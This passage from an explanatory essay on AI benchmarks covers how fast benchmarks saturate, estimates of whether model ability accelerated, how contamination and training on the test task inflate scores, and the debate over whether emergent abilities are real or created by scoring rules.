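One way around the trade-off is to stop giving every model the same questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) borrows the method of computerised school tests that get harder as a student answers correctly. It uses earlier results to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, then picks questions that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model being tested. This saves testing time, but someone still has to write questions hard enough for the strongest models.

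Another way is to join many narrow benchmarks end to end, as Epoch AI does in an index that now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. As one benchmark saturates, a harder one replaces it, provided enough models have been tested on both.

### Where the formula is weak

A single number does not fully capture a model's ability. Epoch AI finds that scores on a typical benchmark have a correlation of 0.90 with the index, but individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are inflated because each benchmark's scores also help determine the index. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers explain most of the differences between models' scores. The first is general ability, and the second mostly reflects how far a model leans towards coding, as the Claude models do.

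To predict a transition, v should be the rate at which models are gaining the particular mix of skills that the benchmark needs, which can differ from the general trend. For example, Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three other measures but no sign of one on WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on those conditions in training. If so, 14 points a year is too fast for WeirdML, and its transition will take longer than 47 months. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration.

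The logistic curve is also a modeling choice. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two predicted scores the researchers had held back about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation, with typical errors of about ten percentage points for both.

The choice between a straight line and a logistic curve matters most near the ends of the transition. A straight line as steep as the logistic curve at its midpoint takes 3.2/α to rise from 10% to 90%, which is 27% less than the logistic curve's 4.39/α. For ARC-AGI-1, that would be 13 months instead of 18. Between 20% and 80%, the difference is only 13%. The gap would be smaller in practice because the best-fitting line would be less steep. Still, the predicted 10–90 length depends on an assumption about the tails that the data don't confirm or rule out.

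The formula is least reliable for new benchmarks on which every model still scores near zero. A score of 1% could equally come from a steep benchmark (slope 0.25) whose difficulty is 18 ECI points above the model's ability or a shallow one (slope 0.1) that is 46 points above. If ability rises by 14 points a year, models would reach 50% on the first in 16 months and on the second in more than three years. Only higher scores can distinguish the two cases. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

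Errors in the answer key can also distort the fit. With a slope of 0.21, GPT-5's score on the first version of FrontierMath implies a difficulty of about 155 if the ceiling is 100%, but between 150 and 151 if the ceiling is corrected for errors. Epoch AI now rescales scores for known error rates before fitting the curve, which removes this problem for audited benchmarks.

### Whether ability has a natural scale

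Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. One objection is that benchmark scores can't establish this. If someone relabeled the stretch from 140 to 150 as 20 points and redrew every benchmark's curve to match, every predicted score would stay the same.

The redrawn curves would no longer be logistic, but nobody has shown that they should be. Epoch AI's method gets its equal steps by assuming that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. It would be surprising if chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks all met that condition. Intelligence tests have the same problem. A person with an IQ of 115 does better than one with an IQ of 100, but no test result can show that the step from 100 to 115 is as large as the step from 130 to 145.

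This is a good argument against inferring much from the straightness of the ability trend, but it weakens the account of transition lengths much less. Relabelling the scale doesn't change the dates on which a model first scored 10% and 90%, so the time between them stays the same. As in the earlier argument about units, where relabelling stretches part of the scale, v goes up and the slopes go down by the same factor, so the predicted length doesn't change.

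Comparisons between benchmarks of equal difficulty also hold if the scale is stretched. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML both have their midpoint at 145.4, so stretching the scale there changes both slopes by the same factor, and ARC-AGI-1 remains about 2.6 times as steep around that point.

The objection is stronger when the benchmarks differ in difficulty. GSM8K has a slope of 0.13 and a difficulty of about 107, while OTIS Mock AIME has a slope of 0.25 and a difficulty of about 138. On Epoch AI's scale, the harder benchmark therefore has the narrower spread of question difficulty. If the scale instead counted every point near 138 as two, the slopes would be about equal, and ability would be rising twice as fast in that region. Benchmark scores fit both descriptions, so we can't tell from them whether recent transitions are short because designers now write questions of more similar difficulty or because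 AI progress has sped up.

Measuring difficulty another way could help separate the two explanations. The best candidate so far is the time people need for a task. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found that a straight line explained 85% of the variation. This scale still requires a choice between counting in hours and counting in doublings. But a tester who has timed people on every task can calculate a benchmark's difficulty spread directly, without using model scores or assuming a curve. If newer benchmarks had as wide a spread in doublings as older ones, narrower question sets could not explain their shorter transitions.

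## How to tell general progress from training aimed at the test

General progress should raise scores on many unrelated benchmarks at once, including ones that developers ignore. Training aimed at a test should raise scores mostly on well-known benchmarks, and those gains should shrink when testers switch to new questions. Both have shortened the time benchmarks take to go from near zero to saturation, but nobody has reliably measured the effect of targeted training on the leading models.

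### How fast general ability has risen

The rate of 0.55 units a year is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models that were the best at their release. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To check whether a few benchmarks were responsible, they repeated the calculation a hundred times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on one or two tests that developers happened to target.

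A single straight line may be too simple to describe how ability has risen over time. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line one change in slope, the best fit put it in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. For a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI-1, the length formula gives a transition of 30 months at the earlier pace and 15 months at the later one.

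When the researchers tested their method on artificial data, it usually found a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also found a speed-up in 38% of the cases where there was none. The speed-up in the real data fell just short of the twofold change they had required for a detection, so on its own it only suggests that progress accelerated.

Epoch AI later ran a similar analysis on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Like the earlier one, it found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The two analyses share many scores, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Growth in METR's time horizons, which are based on different tasks, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

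The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the bend. The method may explain the gap. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so the steeper line has to start rising before the jump.

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its forecasts for the following six months. The best forecasts for the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined maths index came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear from these data whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

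All three measures lean towards programming and maths. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, is also a programming benchmark, so the subject can't be the whole explanation.

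### Compute, algorithms and longer reasoning

Ho and colleagues separate the effect of training compute from everything else with the formula

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's ability, F is the compute used to train it, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The constant k measures how much ability rises with extra compute. To estimate k, the researchers compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models of the same generation share a training recipe, so their differences in ability should come mainly from compute. k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units to C.

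Among the best models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold each year. Better algorithms therefore account for a little over half of the 0.55 units. Training compute accounts for the remaining 0.25, which would require it to grow about 4.5-fold a year.

This split is rough. Algorithms contribute 0.26 to 0.40 units a year, depending on which LLaMA generation k comes from, and statistical uncertainty widens that range to about 0.1 to 0.5.

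"Algorithms" here covers everything that raises scores without more training compute, including better data, longer reasoning and training on questions similar to those in a benchmark. If a developer trains a model on thousands of exam questions and its exam scores go up, the formula counts the gain as algorithmic progress.

More compute per question explains some of the gain from reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used far more tokens and scored eight points higher on GPQA Diamond with its reasoning mode on. Given GPQA's slope, that gain corresponds to about 3.4 ECI points, or three months of progress at 14 ECI points a year. The full effect of reasoning is probably larger, because switching the mode off doesn't undo the training behind it. Epoch AI points out that longer reasoning, more compute per question and heavier use of reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months of each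 other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Nearly all of the earlier period comes after the April 2024 acceleration, so this would be a second one.

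If the whole frontier sped up that much, a transition that used to take 18 months would take nine and a half. But other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, and the same transition would then take 13 months.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case other developers' earlier gains may overstate their models' progress, and 1.4 may be too low. Any estimate of how much general progress has sped up therefore depends partly on how much other developers trained for the tests.

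Outsiders can't check most of the supporting evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

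METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster the researchers would have to be for that estimate to hold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

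Ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Progress on algorithms depends on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally and experiment compute doesn't change, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, though she considers her figure very uncertain. Anthropic employees informally report a twelvefold gain.

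Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute would grow, because faster researchers have more ideas to test and the company therefore has good reason to buy more compute. He models algorithmic progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. If labour and compute grow in proportion, labour contributes 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. On this view, researchers also need less help from AI than Cotra calculates. Either explanation of the acceleration is compatible with a real increase in ability.

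### How scores can rise faster than ability

A model can learn a benchmark's answers if they appear in its training data. This is called contamination. For example, GPT-5.2 memorized fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Contamination can make a score badly misleading but still have little effect on how long scores take to go from near zero to saturation.

Suppose a fifth of the items, chosen at random, leak after scores have passed 10%. Models get those items right from memory, so they score 90% overall once they can solve 87.5% of the rest. On a logistic curve, this shortens an 18-month transition from 10% to 90% by about one month, or by about three if half the items leak. The effect is larger if the leaked items are the hardest ones, because models would otherwise solve those last. A leak can also make the transition look longer. If a fifth of the answers leak while scores are still near zero,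 the score passes 10% immediately, so the measured transition starts too early.

Selective reporting raises scores without changing the model. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will average 2.3 points above the mean. Near the top of GPQA Diamond, where the frontier score was rising about a point a month, publishing only the best run would make the transition appear to end more than two months early. Developers can also make a model's progress look more general than it was by leaving out benchmarks on which it did badly. Independent testers who run every model on the same benchmarks avoid both problems.

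Practice on similar tasks is harder to detect because it can raise scores on every question, including ones the model has never seen.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt studied the use of knowledge about an evaluation's tasks during training, which they call "training on the test task". For example, adding multiple-choice exam questions to the training data counts as training for MMLU, even if none of the questions come from MMLU. They don't regard this training as cheating, but it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more of it than others.

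The researchers compared more than 50 openly available base models (models not yet turned into chatbots). With the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models. Near the middle of GSM8K's curve, 17 points correspond to roughly five ECI points, or eight months of progress at the pace before April 2024.

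To correct for differences in practice, the researchers gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using multiple-choice questions for MMLU and worked maths problems for GSM8K. Similarly, if only one of two students has seen past exam papers, their scores are better evidence of ability once both have studied the same papers. The older models gained much more from the practice, and afterwards the newer ones had no statistically significant advantage at equal compute.

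The format of the questions also mattered. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. They did have an advantage when the researchers rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice.

These results make it less clear how to interpret the 0.30 units a year that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms. On MMLU and GSM8K, practice was enough to explain the whole advantage of newer open models at equal compute. But the study predates reasoning models and didn't include the leading closed models, which outsiders usually can't retrain in this way. It therefore shows that practice can have a large effect, but it doesn't provide a correction for today's frontier scores.

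Training on tasks like those in a benchmark can also produce real ability. A model trained on thousands of software repairs may score higher on SWE-bench because it has become better at repairing software. Such a gain is misleading only if people take it as evidence of general progress, or if it disappears when the task's format changes.

### What a comparison of 60 benchmarks shows

If training on exposed questions drives saturation, benchmarks with secret questions should saturate more slowly. Akhtar and colleagues tested this idea and several others on their 60 text benchmarks, which were 1 to 114 months old. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, number of items and whether its test data were public.

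Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

This standard error uses √n, where n is the number of items, in place of the usual n, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 when the gap is much larger than the error. The 29 benchmarks classed as highly saturated have an index of at least 0.7.

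Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a benchmark of 400 items. SE is then 9.9 points, R is 0.20 and the index is 0.96. With the ordinary standard error of 2.2 points, the index would be 0.44, well below the cut-off.

| Property | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated among benchmarks up to two years old, 54.5% among those over five | Trend not statistically significant |
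| Number of items | Larger benchmarks less saturated | Partly a result of the formula |
| Public or private test data | No significant difference | 56 public, only 4 private |
| Multiple choice or open answers | No meaningful difference | Says little about any one benchmark |
| English only or multilingual | English-only more saturated | Multilingual benchmarks 16 months younger on average |
| Who wrote the items | Expert-written less saturated at similar ages | Groups differ in age overall |

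The finding of "no difference" for private benchmarks is weak evidence, because four benchmarks are too few to show whether secrecy is useless or very effective. About 48% of all the benchmarks were highly saturated. If the rate is the same for private ones, there is a 7% chance that none of the four would be highly saturated. So even that result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

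Part of the effect of benchmark size comes from how the index is calculated. If the benchmark in the example had 10,000 items instead of 400 and the scores stayed the same, the index would fall from 0.96 to 0.82. More items make it easier to tell models apart, but this doesn't mean scores on larger benchmarks climb more slowly.

Older benchmarks were consistently more saturated in a statistical model that considered all the benchmark properties together. Akhtar and colleagues suggest this is because developers repeatedly optimise for familiar tests, but they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify the cause. General progress would produce the same pattern even if no developer trained for the tests, because a benchmark's questions stay equally hard while models improve. Separating the two causes would require comparing old and new benchmarks of equal difficulty.

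The study also can't measure how quickly scores rose, because it checks each benchmark only once. A six-year-old saturated benchmark might have gone from near zero to saturation in six months or in five years. Keeping the test data private could double that time, and the benchmark would still look saturated if the researchers checked it late enough.

The count of 29 also depends heavily on the settings. There are five saturation categories, and only 48% of benchmarks stayed in the same one when the third-best model was used instead of the fifth. Only 18% did when the ordinary standard error was used. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 in both cases, so it is more reliable than the claim that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

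### Benchmarks that developers report and ones they don't

Ho and colleagues tested for targeted training more directly. Developers have more reason to train for benchmarks on which they publish scores, so targeted training should raise a model's estimated ability more on those benchmarks than on ones they never mention. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two groups similar in difficulty, leaving nine reported and ten unreported.

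Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a gap equal to two or three months of progress. The researchers divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark fixed the scale, so the gap was not statistically significant.

This comparison is some evidence against the idea that most of the rise in ability comes from training for famous tests, but with 19 benchmarks it could miss a moderate effect. If chance gaps are normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of at least 0.10 units. A true gap of 0.3 units, more than six months of progress, would still be compatible with the data.

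The comparison also can't detect training that raises scores equally on reported and unreported benchmarks. For example, training on many kinds of coding problems could raise scores on both SWE-bench Verified, which is reported, and the unreported GSO-Bench, which tests how well models can make software run faster. The gap between the two groups would stay small even if the training did little for abilities outside coding.

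The gap shortens a transition only if it grows during the climb, because a constant gap would bring the start and the end forward by the same amount. If it grew from zero to 0.12 units while models climbed ARC-AGI-1, the transition would take between 16 and 17 months instead of about 19. That reduction is too small to account for a fall from four years to 18 months.

### A checklist for a rising score

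Four comparisons can help to determine whether a rise on a particular benchmark reflects general progress.

- Test the model on fresh items, written after its training ended. The new items may be harder by accident, so also test an older model that could not have seen either set. Suppose the older model scores 40% on both sets, while the new one scores 85% on the original items and 70% on the fresh ones. With 200 items in each set, the standard error of the whole comparison is about six points, so the 15-point drop is probably more than chance.

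- Use private variants of the items, for example with different numbers or names. A drop on these suggests that the model memorised answers. If there is no drop, it may still have practised on the same kind of task, because practice helps with the variants too. Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing hidden items regularly, since a fixed set becomes an easier target over time.

- Look at related benchmarks, especially ones that developers don't report. The model's scores on these give an estimate of its ability, from which the slope formula predicts its score on the benchmark in question. Such predictions are typically off by about ten points, so a small excess means little. If a model does much better than predicted on one coding benchmark but not on others, targeted training is a likely explanation. If it does better on all of them, its coding ability has probably improved, even if its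 general ability has not.

- Include items far from the training data, with an unfamiliar format, subject or set of tools. A low score on these doesn't make the original gain false, since the model may have acquired a real but narrow skill. Where testers can retrain the models, they should also give old and new ones the same practice before comparing them. If the newer model's lead then disappears, practice is enough to explain it.

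## How to judge whether a sharp rise is a sudden gain in ability

A benchmark score can jump even when ability is rising steadily and nobody has trained the model for the test. For example, a model may get no credit for a many-step answer until nearly all the steps are right. Since 2022, researchers have debated how many of the jumps in language models' scores come from scoring rules like this and how many come from abilities that appear suddenly.

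### What counts as an emergent ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As model size increases, scores stay close to random guessing and then rise well above it, so a large model's score can't be predicted from the scores of small ones. Their definition is the one researchers use most, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

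Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from earlier work. The table gives the scale at which some of them first appeared. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to set them.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
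| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. PaLM, which was trained with about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance without the redesign they had proposed.

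Wei and colleagues also considered whether scoring rules could explain the jumps. They looked at six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, on which small models scored close to chance. As these models grew, they assigned steadily more probability to the right answers, although their scores didn't move. The researchers still thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because they couldn't use it to predict the point at which a score would start to rise, and because some of the jumps were on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer that could be partly right.

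### The argument that scoring rules create the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the reported jumps come from the choice of metric. They start from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of the number of parameters N. If an answer has L tokens and each has the same independent chance of being right, then

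accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

where c and α are constants and α is negative. Accuracy here means that every token is correct. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), so it falls in proportion to the error on each token and shows no jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method can produce a sharp rise, using four versions of GPT-3 that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When an answer had to be completely right, scores on the longer sums jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer correct, the models improved smoothly with size.

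Small test sets made the jump look sharper. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 30% of the time, three times the rate expected from guessing. It gets the whole answer right about once in 400 questions, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

They also found that two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities listed as emergent on BIG-Bench. Both metrics are standard, so they would account for some of these abilities even if they were no more likely than others to produce jumps. BIG-Bench also has about 88,000 combinations of task, metric and model family, enough for a few to show a jump by chance.

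The most direct evidence that a scoring method can produce a sharp rise comes from image models, for which nobody had reported sudden abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They got similar jumps by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

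These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump without any sudden change in the model. Some jumps may have other causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Twenty correct steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. If the model's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the task rises from 12% (0.9²⁰) to 82% (0.99²⁰).

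| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The scoring rule delays the climb in the 20-step column more than it shortens it, although the rise looks abrupt. Suppose accuracy per step follows a logistic curve and takes 18 months to rise from 10% to 90%. The 20-step score reaches 10% only when accuracy per step is 89%, almost 18 months after accuracy per step passed 10%. The 20-step score then takes another 13 months to reach 90%. With more steps, the climb starts even later but still takes at least about 70% of the original 18 months.

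In Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without making it any steeper, when model size is on a logarithmic scale. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains well why scores stay near zero for a long time, but not why the transition shortened from four years to 18 months.

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is still the right one. If an AI agent fills in 20 web pages to book a trip and enters the wrong date on one, it has booked the wrong trip. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent needs to know whether it succeeds 12% or 82% of the time, and its average accuracy per page is much less useful. The same is true of a cyberattack that fails at the first error. Partial credit is more informative when a person will check and repair the result, as with a draft translation.

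So a model's usefulness can jump even though nothing sudden has happened inside it. The jump is still real under the metric argument, but someone who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

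At a 50% success rate, H is about 7 steps when p is 90% and 69 steps when p is 99%. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only nine points near its ceiling, although the model can now do tasks about ten times as long.

The researchers then tested how closely real models match this pattern. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total of the named words' numbers. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps.

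Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, later accuracy dropped further. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

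Learning to correct mistakes can also produce a jump in scores. If a model with 90% accuracy per step learns to notice and fix four out of five of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 98% and its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 12% to 67%, even though its first attempt at each step is no better than before.

### Thresholds that remain under a finer measure

If scoring rules caused every jump, all the jumps would disappear under a continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text and compared each model's scores on 12 benchmarks with its average loss on that text.

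On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese version of GSM8K and a Chinese exam called C-Eval), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. The rise began at the same loss in small models with long training and large models with short training.

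Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option. They also found it with the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. Du and colleagues argue that an improving Brier score can be misleading. On four-option questions, a model that always gives A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, where lower is better, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of progress.

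This is good evidence that some thresholds don't depend on the metric, but Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below the threshold. They also didn't try a continuous measure on GSM8K, where problems take several steps but the answer is marked only right or wrong, so the metric argument could still apply there.

Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions may explain part of a sharp rise on MMLU, but not all of it, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start.

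One possible cause of real thresholds is that a task needs several skills at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image generators, uses a simple formula for this. If a model has a chance p of learning any one skill in each period of training, the probability that it has learned all n skills by time t is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If a model has a 50% chance of having learned each skill, it has only a 6% chance of being able to do a task that needs four of them. That rises to 66% when the chance for each skill is 90%. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20 steps, but here the model can't do the task until it has learned all four skills, whichever scoring rule is used.

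*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) derives a rate for this process. Under its assumptions, each tenfold increase in scale at least doubles the number of skills a language model can combine at a given level of competence, from two to four to eight. Although this progress is steady, a benchmark made only of tasks that need eight skills could still look flat for a long time.

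Some tasks may also need a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve unless it has enough layers, and presents it as a counterexample to the metric argument. The counterexample is clear, but it comes from an artificial task.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines sudden changes during 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of small open models. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive saved copies of the model. The jump came at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models.

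Each jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which control what earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Copying up to 16 of the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump reproduced most of the improvement. Both versions were given the same test, so a scoring rule can't explain this. But the models had at most 410 million parameters, and each test was a single prompt. A benchmark with hundreds of different items would average many such jumps into a smooth curve, as EdgeBench did.

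Luck in training can also turn gradual change into a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, randomly reset the last layers of a small Qwen2.5 model 80 different ways and trained each copy on the same mixture of news and MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they couldn't produce a valid answer, and the rest scored 25% or more. The two groups were still distinct when the researchers measured loss. A model three times as large reached the upper group every time.

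In a separate addition task with hundreds of training runs per model size, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average over all runs rose more gradually. Developers usually train one model of each size, so they see only one of the possible results for that size. A steep rise between two models may mean that the larger one was much more likely to learn the skill, or that the smaller one failed to learn it by chance.

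### Jumps in the training of reasoning models

Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, may produce sudden gains more often than ordinary training. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward and has almost nothing to learn from. Once it succeeds occasionally, it can learn from those successes, and as it succeeds more often, it can learn faster.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that the share of problems on which a model passed every test stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. This happened with two models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-14B, on three families of programming problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified setting in which each task is much longer than the one before. The success rate on the longer task stays near zero for most of the training, then climbs rapidly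 to mastery once it reaches 1%, the level the proof defines as visible.

The metric argument may not explain the rise here, because the all-or-nothing score, passing every test, is also the reward used to train the model. A reward that gives no credit for partial success can delay the learning itself, so a finer measure applied afterwards could still find a real jump. Neither study covers the leading reasoning models, whose developers don't publish scores from the middle of training.

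### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

How sharply a score rises doesn't determine whether the rise was predictable. Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict largely because they depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. If a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%, it answers correctly when the remaining 60% is split evenly, at 20% per wrong option, but incorrectly when the whole 60% goes to one wrong option.

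Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested how the choice of score affects the correlation between training compute and performance on each question. They used five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer with only the wrong options listed, and fell again when they marked each answer right or wrong.

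The Brier score didn't restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the wrong options. This somewhat weakens the argument of the 2023 study, also led by Schaeffer, which had used the Brier score to reveal smooth progress. A continuous metric can remove a jump from a graph without helping much to predict accuracy. Errors on the wrong options don't average out over many questions, so to forecast accuracy, a tester would need to know how each wrong option's probability changes on each question.

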